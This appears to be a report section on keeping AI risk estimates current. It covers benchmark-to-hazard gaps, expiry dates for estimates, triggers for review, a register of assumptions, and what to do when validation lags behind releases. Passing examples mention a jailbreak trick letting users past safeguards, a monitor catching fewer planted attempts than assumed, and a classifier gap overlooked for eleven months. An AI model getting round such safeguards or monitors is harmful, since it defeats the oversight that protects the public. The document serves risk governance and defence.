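A benchmark measures what an AI model can do in a test. The hazard also depends on who can use the model, what they want to do and which safeguards stop them. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get help with an attack, 1% of them get past the safeguards, and 2% of those carry out the attack, which gives 0.2 attacks a year. A new model that doubled the 2% would raise this to 0.4. If somebody instead posted a trick that let half of the 1,000 past the old model's safeguards, there would be ten attacks a year, even though the model's benchmark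 scores had not changed.

Jackson and colleagues describe a gap between what evaluations measure and what risk models need. Researchers design most evaluations to be repeatable and to compare AI models under simplified conditions, but risk models need information about what happens when attackers adapt and an attack has many steps.

Even closely related measures can differ widely. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, while METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. Cotra explains that both could be true because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas and train models. In a simple calculation, their work must speed up by four to nine times to double the overall pace. Hazard is several steps further removed, and nobody knows how to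 convert a gain in scores into a gain in hazard.

A benchmark score may also stop rising while the danger keeps growing, because a benchmark can't measure further improvement once AI models complete nearly every task in it. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to this point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A jump in scores is a good reason to recheck an estimate, but the estimate may also be out of date when scores are flat.

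### Calculating an expiry date

A developer could give each estimate an expiry date, after which nobody may use it to justify a release or wider access until somebody has rechecked it. The date depends on how far the estimate is below the highest acceptable risk:

time left = d × log₂(limit ÷ estimate) − age of the evidence

If the limit is 0.4% a year and the estimate, including its margin, is 0.1%, the hazard can double twice before it reaches the limit. That takes eight months if the hazard doubles every four months. If the tests behind the estimate were three months old when the developer published it, the estimate stays valid for five months after publication. With a seven-month doubling time, it stays valid for 11 months. With a four-month doubling time, an estimate of 0.3% would expire 1.7 months after the tests, before the developer published it.

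Nobody knows the doubling time, so the developer should use a short one from the plausible range and publish the result for a longer one beside it. The developer should also state when it collected the evidence, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does by giving its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March. METR's review of Anthropic's August report appeared almost four months after the date of the AI models it covers, so if the hazard doubled every four months, it had almost doubled by then.

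### Calendar reviews and triggers

Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, and a developer cannot avoid a review by deciding that nothing important has changed. But if the hazard doubles every four months, it will be 1.7 times as large after three months and 2.8 times as large after six.

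Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop generally preferred to update a risk model when the evidence changes substantially, not only on fixed dates. Using fixed dates alone can leave an estimate unrevised during rapid change and waste effort when little has happened.

| Trigger | Example | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| A new AI model | Staff start using a more capable model | Ability tests and every input that depends on them |
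| Wider access | The public gets a model that only staff had used | Numbers of users and attackers; what the model can reach |
| A failed assumption | A monitor catches 80% of planted attempts instead of 99% | Every estimate that relies on the monitor |
| A new kind of incident | An AI model breaks into a real company during a test | The list of scenarios, then the estimates |

Developers already revise their risk ratings in response to incidents. In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

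A trigger works only if someone notices the event. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, says that for eleven months Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content. When the company found it, it retroactively changed its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Regular tests with planted requests might have revealed the gap much sooner.

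A series of small updates can also add up to a large change without any one of them setting off a trigger. The developer should therefore measure each change from the last validated AI model, not from the previous update. It should set numerical triggers in advance, because a company about to release a product has a reason to call a change minor. The estimate would then stay valid until its expiry date or the first trigger, whichever came sooner.

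### A register of assumptions

A developer must know which assumptions it made to notice when one has failed. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumptions behind each input to a risk model, with the evidence for them and how confident the team is. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their risk models, and this register would also list the assumptions behind each model's inputs. The following entries are invented examples.

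| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Owner | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters block 99% of dangerous requests | Planted requests, tested last week | High | Head of safeguards | Filters block less than 98% |
| AI gives novices little help in the laboratory | A trial with AI models from mid-2025 | Low | Head of biology | Novices do clearly better in a new trial |
| Only 20 people can copy the AI model | Access records, checked last month | High | Head of security | An unexplained account or transfer |
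| About 100 people a year would attempt an attack | Six experts' judgment | Low | Threat analyst | Intelligence reports point to more |

In the first row, the fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of dangerous requests that get through. In the second row, the evidence is more than a year old, and AI models have improved since. The owner should order a new trial, or at least widen the range, without waiting for an incident.

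Each owner should be a named person who looks for evidence against the assumption and can suspend the estimate if the assumption fails. If the owner also runs the safeguard, as in the first row, somebody else should do the testing. The Federal Reserve similarly advises banks to assign clear responsibilities and watch for conflicts of interest. It also warns that several risk models may depend on the same assumption. For each assumption, the register should list every estimate that uses it, so that the developer can suspend them all together.

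A failed assumption should suspend the estimate only if its failure would push the estimate over the limit. The team can use sensitivity analysis to identify these assumptions, and other failures can wait for the next review. If every failure stopped a release, stoppages would be frequent. In a risk model with 30 assumptions, each with an independent 2% chance of failing in any month, at least one will fail in 45% of months.

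### If validation takes longer than the gap between releases

Careful reviews take months. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review that relied only on the company's internal report, and it still came out two months after the public version of that report.

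Suppose a developer releases an AI model every 8 weeks, and one team needs 11 weeks to validate the estimate for each. The result for the first model arrives 11 weeks after its release, and the result for the sixth arrives 26 weeks after its release. A second team would prevent the backlog, but each result would still arrive 3 weeks after the next model's release.

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR still accepted the claim, because later tests and the absence of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any key field suggested that the model was not capable enough. Some of this evidence came from months of use after the release, and relying on such evidence fails when the model is dangerous.

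A team can save time by validating only what has changed, which Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. A new AI model may require new tests of its abilities but leave the number of would-be attackers roughly the same. The team would still have to check whether the change affects other inputs. For example, an easier attack might tempt more people to try.

If that is still too slow, the developer has three choices.

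**Delay** is closest to normal banking practice, since banks generally validate a risk model before they first use it. But a bank that delays a new risk model can usually keep using the old one for the same loans. An AI developer cannot assume that its old estimate fits a new AI model, so it has to delay the AI model itself. The delay should begin before staff get access, because some dangers can arise without a public release. Anthropic had no plan to release the internal model it called "Model 2", so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered it.

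**Restricted use** limits exposure while the reviewers work. If a new AI model might be four times as dangerous per user as the old one, the developer could give it to a quarter as many people. This works best for misuse by ordinary customers, where the danger grows roughly with the number of users. It does little against theft or loss of control, because one copy of the model may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

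**A larger margin** is the least burdensome option, but it also gives the least protection. It has an effect only if it pushes the estimate over a limit that somebody enforces, and nobody has validated its size either. If a developer doubled its estimate for each unvalidated release, the estimate would be eight times the original after three releases, and seven-eighths of it would be margin.

A developer can justify using a larger margin for a minor update to an AI model whose estimated risk is far below the limit. For a more capable model, the developer should restrict access until the reviewers finish. If an error in the estimate could lead to a terminal event, the developer should delay even internal use, because nobody could correct the estimate afterwards.
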